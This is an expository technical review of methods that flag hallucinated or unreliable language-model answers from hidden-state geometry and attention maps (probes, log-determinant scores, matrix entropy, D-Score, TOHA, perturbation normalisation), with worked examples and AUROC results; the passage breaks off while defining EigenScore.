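# Detecting unreliable language model outputs from activation geometry, and the limits of such detectors

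## Unreliable answers, hidden states and detector scores

A large language model writes an answer by predicting one small piece of text at a time. Some answers are false, and false answers often read as smoothly as true ones. An answer that is false or unsupported by its source, but stated as if it were sound, is usually called a hallucination. A person can catch hallucinations by checking answers against a reference work or the web. For cases where no reference is available or checking takes too long, researchers have turned to the numbers inside the model. As a model processes an answer, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. These may spread out or bunch together, fill many dimensions or few, and lie near some reference point or far from it. Detectors based on activation geometry turn such properties into a score and flag the answers whose scores look suspicious.

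Nearly all the evidence about such detectors comes from publicly downloadable (open-weight) models with up to about 70 billion parameters. It is mostly unknown whether the findings hold for the strongest commercial models, because outsiders cannot access their activations.

Those models still guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a November report from a company that benchmarks AI models, gives a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark behind this figure, a set of 6,000 hard factual questions that a model answers without search or other tools. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the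 number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it got partly right or abstained on. If a model got 600 of 1,000 questions right, a rate of 59% would mean 236 wrong answers among the remaining 400, or 23.6% of all the questions.

Language models make false statements partly because they write one token at a time. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give the example of a model writing about Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. It began plausibly with "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of". Morocco is a kingdom, so the model could no longer finish the sentence correctly, and it wrote "Niger".

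### Kinds of unreliable output

An answer can fail in several ways, and a detector that catches one kind of failure may miss another. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit et al., 2025) uses templates to separate some of these failures. If the question is "What is 46 × 53?", whose answer is 2438, a response of 2439 is false. A response that answers some other question, even correctly, is off-topic. One that repeats itself several times with a different number each time is incoherent, and one that breaks off early is incomplete. The test set also contains under-confident responses, such as "probably 2438". The paper uses "hallucination" for all five, but a hedged or truncated answer may contain nothing false, so "unreliable output" is a better name for the whole class.

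Lack of support from a source is a separate fault that arises only when the model has a document to work from. Azaria and Mitchell point out that research on summarisation counts a sentence with no basis in the article as a hallucination even if it is true. A summary can also repeat an error in the article, in which case it is supported but false. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, calls truth "correctness" and support from the source "grounding". Of the 159 papers it covers, 146 test correctness and only 11 test grounding.

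All of these faults are relations between the answer and something outside it, such as the facts, the question or a document. A detector instead has access to how the model processed the text. It can use this to estimate whether an output is unusual for the model, which is different from whether the output is true. Liang and colleagues make the same distinction. They define uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's predictive state and note that it has no ground truth of its own, so researchers can only test an uncertainty score against another property that has one.

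The probability that a model assigns to a sentence can be a poor guide to whether the sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, gave "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", probably because the first sentence occurs several times in its training data. Misspelling one name in "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" cut the probability by a factor of more than 100 billion without making the sentence any less true. Hidden states hold more information than these probabilities, but a detector that uses them may still respond to how ordinary a sentence is rather than whether it is true, since a common misconception can be entirely ordinary text. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia as an example of a falsehood that models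 assert as fluently as a fact.

### Hidden states and attention maps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the description that follows comes from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms the vector of each token separately. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$:

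$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{feedforward}_i^{(\ell)}$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the latest token's hidden state by a matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. It converts these scores into probabilities, uses them to pick a token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

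The attention block consists of several parallel attention heads. For each token, a head computes one weight for that token and one for every token before it. The weights are positive, add up to 1, and determine how much of each token's information the head mixes into the current one. If the weights for the fourth token are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, then 60% of its mixture comes from the fourth token itself. Stacking the weights for all tokens as rows gives a square grid called the attention map. The diagonal contains each token's weight for itself, and everything above it is zero because a token cannot receive information from later tokens. Each head in every layer has its own map.

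At any layer, each token in a response has one hidden state of $d$ numbers. Stacking the hidden states of $m$ tokens as rows produces an $m$-by-$d$ matrix. OPT-6.7b and Meta's Llama 2 7B, the two models that Azaria and Mitchell used, each have 32 layers and a $d$ of 4,096. A response of 20 tokens therefore produces a 20-by-4,096 matrix at each layer, which is 81,920 numbers per layer and about 2.6 million across all 32 layers.

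Those numbers are hard for a person to interpret individually, so it is more useful to treat each row as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The response is then a cloud of 20 points with measurable properties: its spread, the number of dimensions it occupies (at most 20 here, whatever $d$ is), its distance from other clouds and the direction in which it lies. "Activation geometry" refers to these properties. Some detectors apply similar statistics to the attention maps.

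### From hidden states to a flag

A detector computes a single score from the hidden states of one or more layers, and flags an answer if its score falls on the wrong side of a chosen threshold. Deciding what to do with a flagged answer, such as having a person check it or withholding it, is a separate step.

Running such a detector requires access to the model's internal computation, which Liang and colleagues call white-box access. Methods based on token probabilities require less access, and methods that compare several written answers can work from the text alone. Usually only the company behind a closed commercial model can use its hidden states, although a few methods get around this by running the text through a second, open model and using that model's hidden states.

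Detectors also differ in whether researchers need labelled answers to build them. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the hidden states of answers already marked right or wrong. A label-free detector instead uses a fixed formula, such as a measure of spread. Researchers still have to choose a layer and a threshold for it, though, and they often do this by trying several on labelled answers.

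Probes came to prominence first. In April 2023 Azaria and Mitchell released SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), a small neural network with three hidden layers that takes as input the hidden state of a statement's final token. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that facts it had learned about cities, for example, would not help it classify statements about chemical elements. Half the statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier's accuracy averaged 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, at the best layer of each. When they instead gave OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and had it judge the statements itself, its accuracy was about 54%. They took the gap as evidence that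 the hidden states contain information about truth that the model's own judgments do not reflect.

In 2024 several groups turned from trained classifiers to statistics that describe the geometry of hidden states. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has a model answer the same question several times and measures how widely the answers' hidden states scatter. Its measure, EigenScore, is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix (roughly, the average log of the scatter along each axis). LLM-Check (Sriramanan and colleagues, 2024) requires only one response and measures the volume that its hidden states span. Yin and colleagues (2024) estimated the number of dimensions that hidden states occupy locally. These formulas don't require labelled answers, which are expensive, but probes remain more common.

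### Measuring a detector with AUROC

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one:

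| | Right answer, 0.8 | Right answer, 0.3 | Right answer, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, 0.9 | correct order | correct order | correct order |
| Wrong answer, 0.7 | reversed | correct order | correct order |
| Wrong answer, 0.4 | reversed | correct order | correct order |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. A value well below 0.5 means the score carries information but tends to put pairs in the wrong order.

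AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the example would leave it at 0.78. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors with different scales, but it does not supply a threshold, and a score of 0.9 does not imply a 90% chance of error. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example catches two of the three wrong answers and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third without adding a false alarm, but nobody could know that without the labels. Calibration, which is how closely scores match real error frequencies, needs a separate test. Liang and colleagues found that 81 of the 146 papers on correctness report only measures of ranking such as AUROC.

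Labels make a large difference on this scale. Cho and colleagues tested eleven open models, from 124 million to 14 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their probes, trained with labels, reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97, while the label-free features stayed between 0.51 and 0.62, not far above guessing.

### Teacher forcing and live generation

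Those figures come from teacher forcing, in which the experimenter supplies both the question and the answer, runs the model over them and records the hidden states. The alternative is live generation, where the model writes its own answer and someone judges it afterwards.

Teacher forcing lets the experimenter pair the same question with a right and a wrong answer in nearly identical wording, with labels that are certain from the start. Given the same tokens in the same order, a transformer computes the same hidden states whether it wrote the answer or received it, which is why Yeats and colleagues consider supplied answers a reasonable stand-in for natural ones. However, a model might never write the wrong answers that an experimenter invents, and its own mistakes may be subtler.

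Azaria and Mitchell tested SAPLMA, which outputs a probability that a statement is true, on supplied statements and on 245 that OPT-6.7b wrote itself. Three human judges checked the model's statements on the web. SAPLMA classified 60% of these correctly at the layer where it had reached 71% on supplied statements, and 64% at its best layer. It ranked the statements by likely truth better than these accuracies suggest, with an AUROC of 0.76 at the best layer. With the threshold at 0.5, SAPLMA accepted about 70% of the statements, while the judges had accepted just under half. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the statements to choose a stricter threshold, around 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

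One difficulty with live generation is that somebody has to decide what is true. The three judges agreed almost perfectly, yet they marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although according to Azaria and Mitchell it is true in winter. Supplied answers avoid such disputes and remain standard in research on probes. Cho and colleagues used them throughout and left free generation to later work. However, the way experimenters construct supplied answers can inflate a detector's score.

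## Spread of hidden states and attention within one response

The label-free detectors that take the least compute need only one response and one pass through the model. They measure how widely the tokens' hidden states spread out, or compute a related measure from the attention maps. Most are based on the assumption that a model's hidden states spread more widely for wrong text than for correct text. Tests only partly support this assumption. The best-known statistics detect wrong arithmetic well, but they do little better than guessing when several subjects are mixed, and two of them rank contradictory answers as more reliable than correct ones.

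### The Gram matrix

Let $H$ be the $m$-by-$d$ matrix of a text's hidden states at one layer. Multiplying $H$ by its own transpose gives the Gram matrix:

$$G = HH^{\top}$$

The entry of $G$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the hidden states of tokens $i$ and $j$, which is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. For a text of 20 tokens, $G$ is only 20 by 20 even if each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so working with it takes little compute.

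The eigenvalues of $G$, written $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_m$, describe the shape of the cloud of points. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the points' squared coordinates along one of $m$ perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the hidden states' squared lengths. If every hidden state pointed the same way, the first eigenvalue would equal this total and the others would be zero. The eigenvalues would all be equal if the hidden states had equal lengths and were at right angles to each other.

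This measures spread around the origin of the space. Statisticians usually subtract the average point first, to measure spread around that point instead. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024) tried both in *LLM-Check* and saw no noticeable difference.

### Three ways to summarise the eigenvalues

The hidden score, which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced, is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues:

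$$\text{hidden score} = \frac{1}{m}\log\det G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\lambda_i$$

The determinant of $G$ is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the $m$ hidden states, so the hidden score is a log volume adjusted for the number of tokens. The tokens include those of the prompt, so changing the question can change the score even if the answer stays the same.

One can also compute the box's volume one edge at a time, multiplying by each new hidden state's distance from the space spanned by the earlier ones. The hidden score is therefore the average, over all tokens, of the log of this squared distance. A token sharply lowers the score when its hidden state is almost a linear combination of earlier ones, as one would expect in repetitive text.

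Matrix entropy first divides each eigenvalue by their sum, so that they form a set of proportions, and then takes the Shannon entropy of these:

$$q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad \text{matrix entropy} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i\log q_i$$

Its exponential, called the effective rank, is roughly the number of directions along which the hidden states spread substantially. The effective rank lies between 1 and $m$.

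The newest of the three, the D-Score, is a simple count. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, proposed it in July. It uses the singular values of $H$, written $\sigma_i$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $G$, and counts those within a factor $\tau$ of the largest:

$$D_\tau = \text{number of } i \text{ for which } \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i} \le \tau$$

Suppose two texts of three tokens have eigenvalues (8, 1, 1) and (4, 3, 3). Both sets have the same sum, but the second is more evenly distributed. In a third text, every activation is 10 times as large as in the first, so every eigenvalue is 100 times as large.

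| | (8, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 3) | (800, 100, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.69 | 1.19 | 5.30 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.64 | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| Effective rank | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| D-Score with $\tau = 2$ | 1 | 3 | 1 |

All of them rank the second text above the first. Rescaling adds log 100, or 4.6, to the hidden score and leaves the others unchanged. The hidden score therefore depends on both the shape and the size of the cloud, and in this example the change in size affects it far more. A weakness of the D-Score is that it depends on $\tau$. With $\tau = 3$, it would be 3 for every column.

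The statistics also differ in how they treat directions with very little spread. Changing (8, 1, 1) to (8, 1.99, 0.01) keeps the sum at 10 but lowers the hidden score from 0.69 to −0.61, because the logarithm of a tiny number is very negative. Matrix entropy falls only from 0.64 to 0.51.

The matrix entropy of a text of $m$ tokens can't exceed $\log m$, which is 3.0 for 20 tokens and 5.3 for 200, so longer texts tend to get higher values whether or not they are true. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Medina, Isufaj and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing by $1 + \log m$. It also uses a variant of the entropy, $-\log\sum_i q_i^2$, which can be computed directly from the entries of $G$ without finding eigenvalues. The D-Score has the same problem with length, since a text of $m$ tokens can't have more than $m$ directions, and Raimondi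 and colleagues suggest calibrating it separately for different lengths.

*Layer by Layer* (2025) uses matrix entropy to study what the layers of a language model represent, and interprets a low value as compression and a high value as a sign of diverse features. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) similarly uses it to measure how varied the token representations of a prompt are, and notes its resemblance to the log determinant. Researchers did not develop matrix entropy to find errors, and on this interpretation a high value could simply mean that a text has varied content.

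### Why wide spread might signal an error

Papers that use spread as a warning sign give different reasons for doing so. Sriramanan and colleagues observe that a model that writes a falsehood on one attempt often writes the truth on another. They argue that the model must therefore contain the relevant knowledge, and that its internal state should react when it processes text that conflicts with that knowledge. This is a reason to expect the hidden states for true and false text to differ in some way, but not to expect those for false text to be more spread out.

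Medina and colleagues explain why wrong answers might have more widely spread hidden states. They argue that a model's hidden states keep to a tight, consistent direction when it retrieves a fact it has stored well, and drift through loosely related directions when it lacks the fact. A model that has not stored a historical figure's birth year might still generate a four-digit number with high confidence while its hidden states drift through neighbouring concepts. Their main illustration is a plot of answers to trivia questions by Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Wrong answers concentrate at high matrix entropy, including some whose tokens the model generated with high confidence. This correlation, from one model on one dataset, does not establish that the hidden states drifted through neighbouring concepts.

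According to Raimondi and colleagues, the hidden states for a false statement encode what the text asserts and may also encode counter-evidence, doubt or a correction. If this extra information lies in new directions, the cloud of hidden states spreads out. They prove that if a text adds $q$ directions at right angles to the existing ones, each strong enough to pass the threshold and none stronger than the strongest existing one, the D-Score rises by at least $q$. The proof is sound, but it assumes that false statements add such directions, which is the part most in doubt. Raimondi and colleagues call this assumption idealised and say that a long or complex text could raise the score in the same way. They also don't expect the score to work on errors that the model cannot recognise.

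They tested this last point by asking each model whether a passage contained a hallucination, then leaving out the hallucinated passages it had failed to recognise. If the account is right, the D-Score should do better on the remaining passages. The results clearly support this prediction only for Llama 3 8B, where AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73. AUROC went from 0.64 to 0.65 with Vicuna 7B and stayed at 0.63 with Llama 2 7B.

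On natural text, these statistics detect errors only modestly well. Sriramanan and colleagues tested them on 167 passages with errors and 167 without from FAVA-Annotation, a dataset of model-written passages in which people marked the errors. The dataset treats "hallucination" broadly, with errors ranging from wrong names to subjective and unverifiable statements. With three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the hidden score reached AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.58, and measures based on token probabilities reached 0.52 to 0.57. With so few passages, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.03, and the hidden-score figures are biased upward because they come from the best of 32 layers.

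The hidden score's performance depended on the kind of error. With Llama 2 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.81 for invented statements and 0.56 for subjective ones. When a model had planted errors in otherwise correct texts through minimal edits, the AUROC was 0.51, while a measure of token-level uncertainty reached 0.77. RAGTruth is a collection of answers and summaries based on supplied documents, in which people marked the claims that the documents do not support. On the RAGTruth summaries that Llama 2 7B had written itself, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.54.

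The D-Score does somewhat better. Raimondi and colleagues report 0.63 to 0.67 on FAVA-Annotation and 0.57 to 0.62 on the RAGTruth summaries, again at the best layer. The D-Score beat the hidden score for every model on both datasets. They do not compare it with the attention score, which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the hidden score. The attention score had already reached 0.68 to 0.72 on FAVA-Annotation with the same three models.

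Matrix entropy on freely written answers has mostly appeared as part of a combined score. Medina and colleagues average it over all layers, which avoids having to pick one, and multiply a measure of token-level uncertainty by one plus this average. The entropy lies between 0 and 1 after the length correction, so it can at most double the token-level uncertainty. Across three models and six datasets, the combined score had a mean AUROC of 0.676, against 0.655 for the average log probability of the tokens alone. It did best on trivia, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.83 for the three models, and worst on long-form answers, with 0.36 to 0.65. It is hard to tell how much the entropy contributes, because none of the 14 methods compared uses matrix entropy alone, and none uses the same token-level measure without it.

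### The attention score

The attention score applies the log determinant to attention maps. Everything above the diagonal of an attention map is zero, and the determinant of such a matrix is just the product of its diagonal entries, which are the tokens' weights for themselves. For a layer with $n$ heads, where $A^{(k)}$ is the map of head $k$:

$$\text{attention score} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log A^{(k)}_{jj}$$

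Suppose that four tokens attend to themselves with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 in some head. The first weight is always 1 because the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to. The average natural log of these weights is −0.53. If the fourth weight were only 0.06, with the rest of that token's attention on earlier tokens, the average would be −1.11. Real scores are much lower. On parts of FAVA-Annotation, Sriramanan and colleagues found averages of about −5, which corresponds to a typical weight of 0.007.

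They associate higher scores with hallucination, and illustrate this with two versions of an article about a television programme. The true version names "The Ballad of Big Al" and the Discovery Channel, and the false one names "The Song of Big Al" and the National Geographic Channel. The average log weight was −5.42 over the false title and −5.85 over the true one. For the channel names, it was −5.83 over the false name and −6.60 over the true one. This may be because the prompt included reference articles about the programme. The model can draw on earlier mentions of a true name, but a false name has none, so its tokens may attend more to themselves.

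The method is fast. Sriramanan and colleagues computed the attention score at all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B in 0.22 seconds per example, and the hidden score in 2.72 seconds. INSIDE, which has to generate several answers first, took about 98 seconds. However, the attention score is not accurate enough to use alone. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the sound passages in FAVA-Annotation, the score caught 15% of the faulty ones with Llama 2 7B and 25% with Vicuna 7B.

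Other groups have had trouble reproducing the attention score's advantage. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, had three open models answer questions from six datasets and asked GPT-4o-mini which answers were wrong. The attention score's AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.59. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, obtained 0.44 to 0.61 with the method of Sriramanan and colleagues on question answering and summarisation. The choice of layer may account for some of the difference, since Sriramanan and colleagues report that the attention score's performance varies widely between layers.

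Researchers disagree about whether strong or weak self-attention is the warning sign. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that strong self-attention indicates a model building coherently on its previous inference and that weak self-attention may indicate a hallucination. The opposite interpretation is also plausible, so plausibility is weak evidence for either. Tests on labelled answers are needed to determine which is right, and the answer may differ between tasks.

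### Attention maps as graphs

The attention score uses only the diagonal of each map, so it doesn't capture which other tokens each token attends to. Several newer methods use the whole map by treating it as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as edge weights.

Binkowski and colleagues use the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the nodes are connected. They set $L = D - A$, where $A$ is the attention map and $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the average weight each token receives from itself and all later tokens. Like $A$, $L$ is zero above the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. If a token gives itself a weight of 0.1 and receives 0.3 on average, its eigenvalue is 0.2. A large eigenvalue therefore marks a token that receives much more weight on average than it gives itself. They hypothesize that hallucinations are associated with bottlenecks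 in the flow of information between tokens.

The method trains a linear classifier on the largest eigenvalues from every head in every layer, so it needs answers already marked right or wrong. AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.89. Most of the gain over the attention score seems to come from the training. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, adding up the log determinants of all heads, as the attention score does, gave 0.53. Training a classifier on the separate log determinants gave 0.84, and replacing them with Laplacian eigenvalues raised this to 0.89.

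Bazarova and colleagues measure how closely attention links the response to the prompt. They designed their method, TOHA, for tasks in which the prompt contains a source document and a "hallucination" is a response that the document does not support. They turn each attention weight $w$ into a distance $1 - w$, so that strongly linked tokens are close together, and set all distances between prompt tokens to zero. Then they find the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. The score is this length divided by the number of response tokens.

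For example, a response might have two tokens. The first has an attention weight of 0.8 on a word in the prompt, and the second has a weight of 0.7 on the first token. If these are the shortest links, their distances are 0.2 and 0.3, and the score is their average, 0.25. If the weights were 0.1 and 0.2 instead, the distances would be 0.9 and 0.8, and the score would be 0.85. A high score means that the response is weakly connected to the prompt.

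TOHA averages this score over at most 10 attention heads, which it chooses using a small set of labelled examples. Fifty examples were enough in tests. AUROCs ranged from 0.56 on news summaries to 0.96 on questions about a supplied passage. A version that needs no labels uses the four heads that most strongly copy text from earlier in the context. With Llama 2 7B, this version got 0.89 on conversational questions and 0.62 on long-form answers. With Mistral 7B, it got 0.77 and 0.66.

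The heads that TOHA chooses also suggest why it works. Many of them are among the model's strongest copying heads. Such a head attends to an earlier occurrence of the current text, and tends to attend to the first token if there is none. Bazarova and colleagues found that these heads often give a strong weight to the first token in unsupported responses. This explanation is more specific than any of those for hidden-state spread, but it explains a missing link to the source and has little to do with whether the response is true. When they measured the links within the whole text, including those between prompt tokens, AUROC on the long-form answers dropped below 0.4 for both models they tried. This suggests that the signal came from the link between response and prompt rather than the overall spread of the text.

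Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, track how the attention graph changes from layer to layer. They average each layer's attention maps over its heads, keep only the strongest links and look for loops, which are closed chains of linked tokens. Zigzag persistence then records the layers at which each loop appears and disappears. They expect accurate text to produce loops that last through many layers, and hallucinations to produce many short-lived ones. A classifier trained on these lifetimes reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.83 on FAVA-Annotation, depending on the model and on how they turned the lifetimes into inputs. Using only the first 70% of the layers gave nearly the same accuracy. Because the classifier learns from labels, these results do not confirm that hallucinations produce more short-lived loops.

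The choice of graph feature makes little difference. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several on the same data. With Llama 3.2 3B, Laplacian eigenvalues and the TOHA distance were within 0.02 of each other on grade-school maths problems and three sets of factual questions. The attention score was 0.07 to 0.13 below both.

### Which faults the statistics respond to

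In natural text, a wrong answer may be longer, vaguer or further off-topic than a right one, so AUROC doesn't show which of these differences a detector responds to. Yeats and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory therefore built a test that changes one property at a time. They used 550 questions with numeric answers: 400 multiplications of numbers from 40 to 59, 70 dates of historical events and 80 tasks that involve counting a repeated word in a sequence. Each correct response follows the same template and quotes the question before answering it, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438."

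They then introduced each of the five kinds of fault at three levels of severity:

- Wrong answers in arithmetic were off by 1 to 9 at the mildest level and by 100 to 999 at the most severe.
- Under-confident answers contained "probably", "maybe" or, at the most severe level, "not". The last of these turns the response into a denial of the correct answer, so it is false as well.
- Off-topic answers came from changing the question in the prompt and keeping the response. At the most severe level, the new question came from another subject.
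- Incoherent answers repeated the response two to four times, and only the last repetition gave the correct number.
- Incomplete answers stopped after 90%, 80% or 70% of the full length.

They ran all the texts through Llama 3.1 8B by teacher forcing and computed the hidden score, matrix entropy and attention score at each of its 32 layers. The table gives AUROCs for the most severe level. The mixed set has 75 arithmetic, 70 history and 80 counting questions.

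| Fault | Questions | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number | History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number | Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number | Mixed | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| "Not" inserted | Mixed | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Off-topic | Mixed | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Contradictory repetition | Mixed | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
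| Cut short | Mixed | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

In arithmetic, all three statistics detect wrong answers well, and they detect large errors more easily than small ones. The hidden score still reaches 0.88 when the answer is off by less than 10. Wrong answers are harder to detect in history, and on counting questions the hidden score and matrix entropy are barely better than guessing.

Mixing the subjects removes most of the detector's remaining ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, because the typical score differs more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Suppose that right and wrong answers score 1.0 and 1.2 in arithmetic, and 2.0 and 2.2 in history. A detector would be perfect within either subject, but in the mixed set a wrong arithmetic answer scores lower than a right history answer. One in four pairs of a right and a wrong answer is then in the wrong order,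 and AUROC drops to 0.75. In the experiment, the scores within each subject also overlap, which makes the loss much worse. This problem would arise constantly with a general-purpose chatbot.

The template may account for much of the high AUROCs for off-topic answers, which otherwise look like the most useful result. A correct response repeats the prompt's question word for word, while an off-topic one quotes a question that is not in the prompt. Repeated words add little volume to the cloud, and they give attention heads an earlier copy to draw on, so both the hidden score and the attention score should be lower for the correct response. Consistent with this, the hidden score worked best at the first layer and the attention score at an early one, where hidden states still mostly reflect the words themselves. Ordinary off-topic answers don't quote the question they answer, so they may be harder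 to detect.

On contradictory repetition, the hidden score has an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranks almost every contradictory response as sounder than almost every correct one. The attention score does nearly the same. Reversing the detector would not help, because it would then rank wrong answers as sounder than right ones. Matrix entropy separates the contradictory responses from the correct ones perfectly.

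Length could partly explain both results. The contradictory responses are up to four times as long as the correct ones, and matrix entropy tends to grow with the number of tokens. The hidden score is an average over tokens, so near-copies of earlier text lower it, and the attention score falls when tokens spread their weights over a longer text. The truncated responses also fit this explanation, since they are shorter than the correct ones, and the hidden and attention scores flag them while matrix entropy tends not to. Yeats and colleagues did not include a long response that repeats the correct answer several times, which would have separated the effect of contradiction from that of length.

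All of these figures are also somewhat optimistic, since each is the highest AUROC over all layers, chosen after seeing the results. Even a useless statistic would usually score a little over 0.5 on the best of 32 layers, so the 0.53 for counting means very little. The best layer was one of the last two for wrong arithmetic but mostly around the middle of the model for history and counting, so someone who had to fix one layer in advance for all subjects would get lower figures. Later controlled tests with other label-free statistics have also found AUROCs close to guessing.

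### Comparing an answer with altered copies

Yeats and colleagues propose a remedy for the differences between subjects, which they call perturbation normalisation. Instead of comparing an answer's score with a fixed threshold, they compare it with the scores of the same response with slightly different numbers in it. They make six copies by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the answer and run each of them through the model. If $f$ is the statistic, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of its values for the copies, the normalised score is:

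$$f^{*} = \frac{f - \mu}{s}$$

The correct number should have a lower score than its neighbours, whereas a wrong number should score about the same as the numbers around it. Suppose the hidden score is 1.00 for the correct answer, 2438, and its six copies score 1.20, 1.25, 1.15, 1.30, 1.20 and 1.10. Their mean is 1.20 and their standard deviation is 0.065, so the normalised score is −3.1. Now suppose the wrong answer 2439 has a score of 1.20. One of its copies is 2438, and if the copies score 1.25, 1.15, 1.00, 1.30, 1.20 and 1.10, the normalised score is 0.3. If scores were higher by 1 for all history questions, subtracting the mean would cancel this out.

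For the smallest errors in the mixed set, the hidden score and matrix entropy both rose from about 0.56 to 0.96, and the attention score rose from 0.55 to 0.89. The last two layers again performed best. These results show that the hidden states contain information about which number is correct, and that differences between subjects had masked it.

The test supplies the location of the answer tokens and a suitable set of alternative answers, and any use of the method outside the test would need another source for both. Yeats and colleagues suggest that a second language model could locate the answer, but they did not try it. Adding or subtracting a little is an obvious way to make alternatives to a whole number, but it is less clear what the alternatives to a person's name, a diagnosis or a paragraph of explanation would be. If they are poorly chosen, a wrong answer could stand out from them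 merely because it reads more naturally. A long answer may also contain many claims, each of which would need its own set of alternatives.

The experimenters also supplied the numbers used as answers in the test. When a model makes its own mistake, it has usually given the wrong number a higher probability than the right one, so the wrong number may be the one that stands out from its neighbours. Yeats and colleagues did not test this. The method needs seven passes through the model instead of one, and Yeats and colleagues do not report whether it works better than simply choosing whichever of the seven candidate numbers the model gives the highest probability.

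## Comparison with repeated answers, neighbours and reference data

Perturbation normalisation compares an answer with altered copies of itself. Older label-free detectors compare it with further answers to the same question, answers to other questions, or a stored set of ordinary texts. The choice of comparison determines which errors a detector cannot detect. For example, a detector that looks for disagreement among repeated answers can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

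### EigenScore and repeated answers

EigenScore, which *INSIDE* introduced, assumes that a model repeats an answer it knows and gives varying answers when it is guessing. The model first answers a question $K$ times, usually 10, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. The detector takes one vector from each answer, the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer, and puts these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$. It then computes:

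$$\Sigma = Z^{\top} J Z, \qquad \text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\log_{10}\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log_{10}\lambda_i$$

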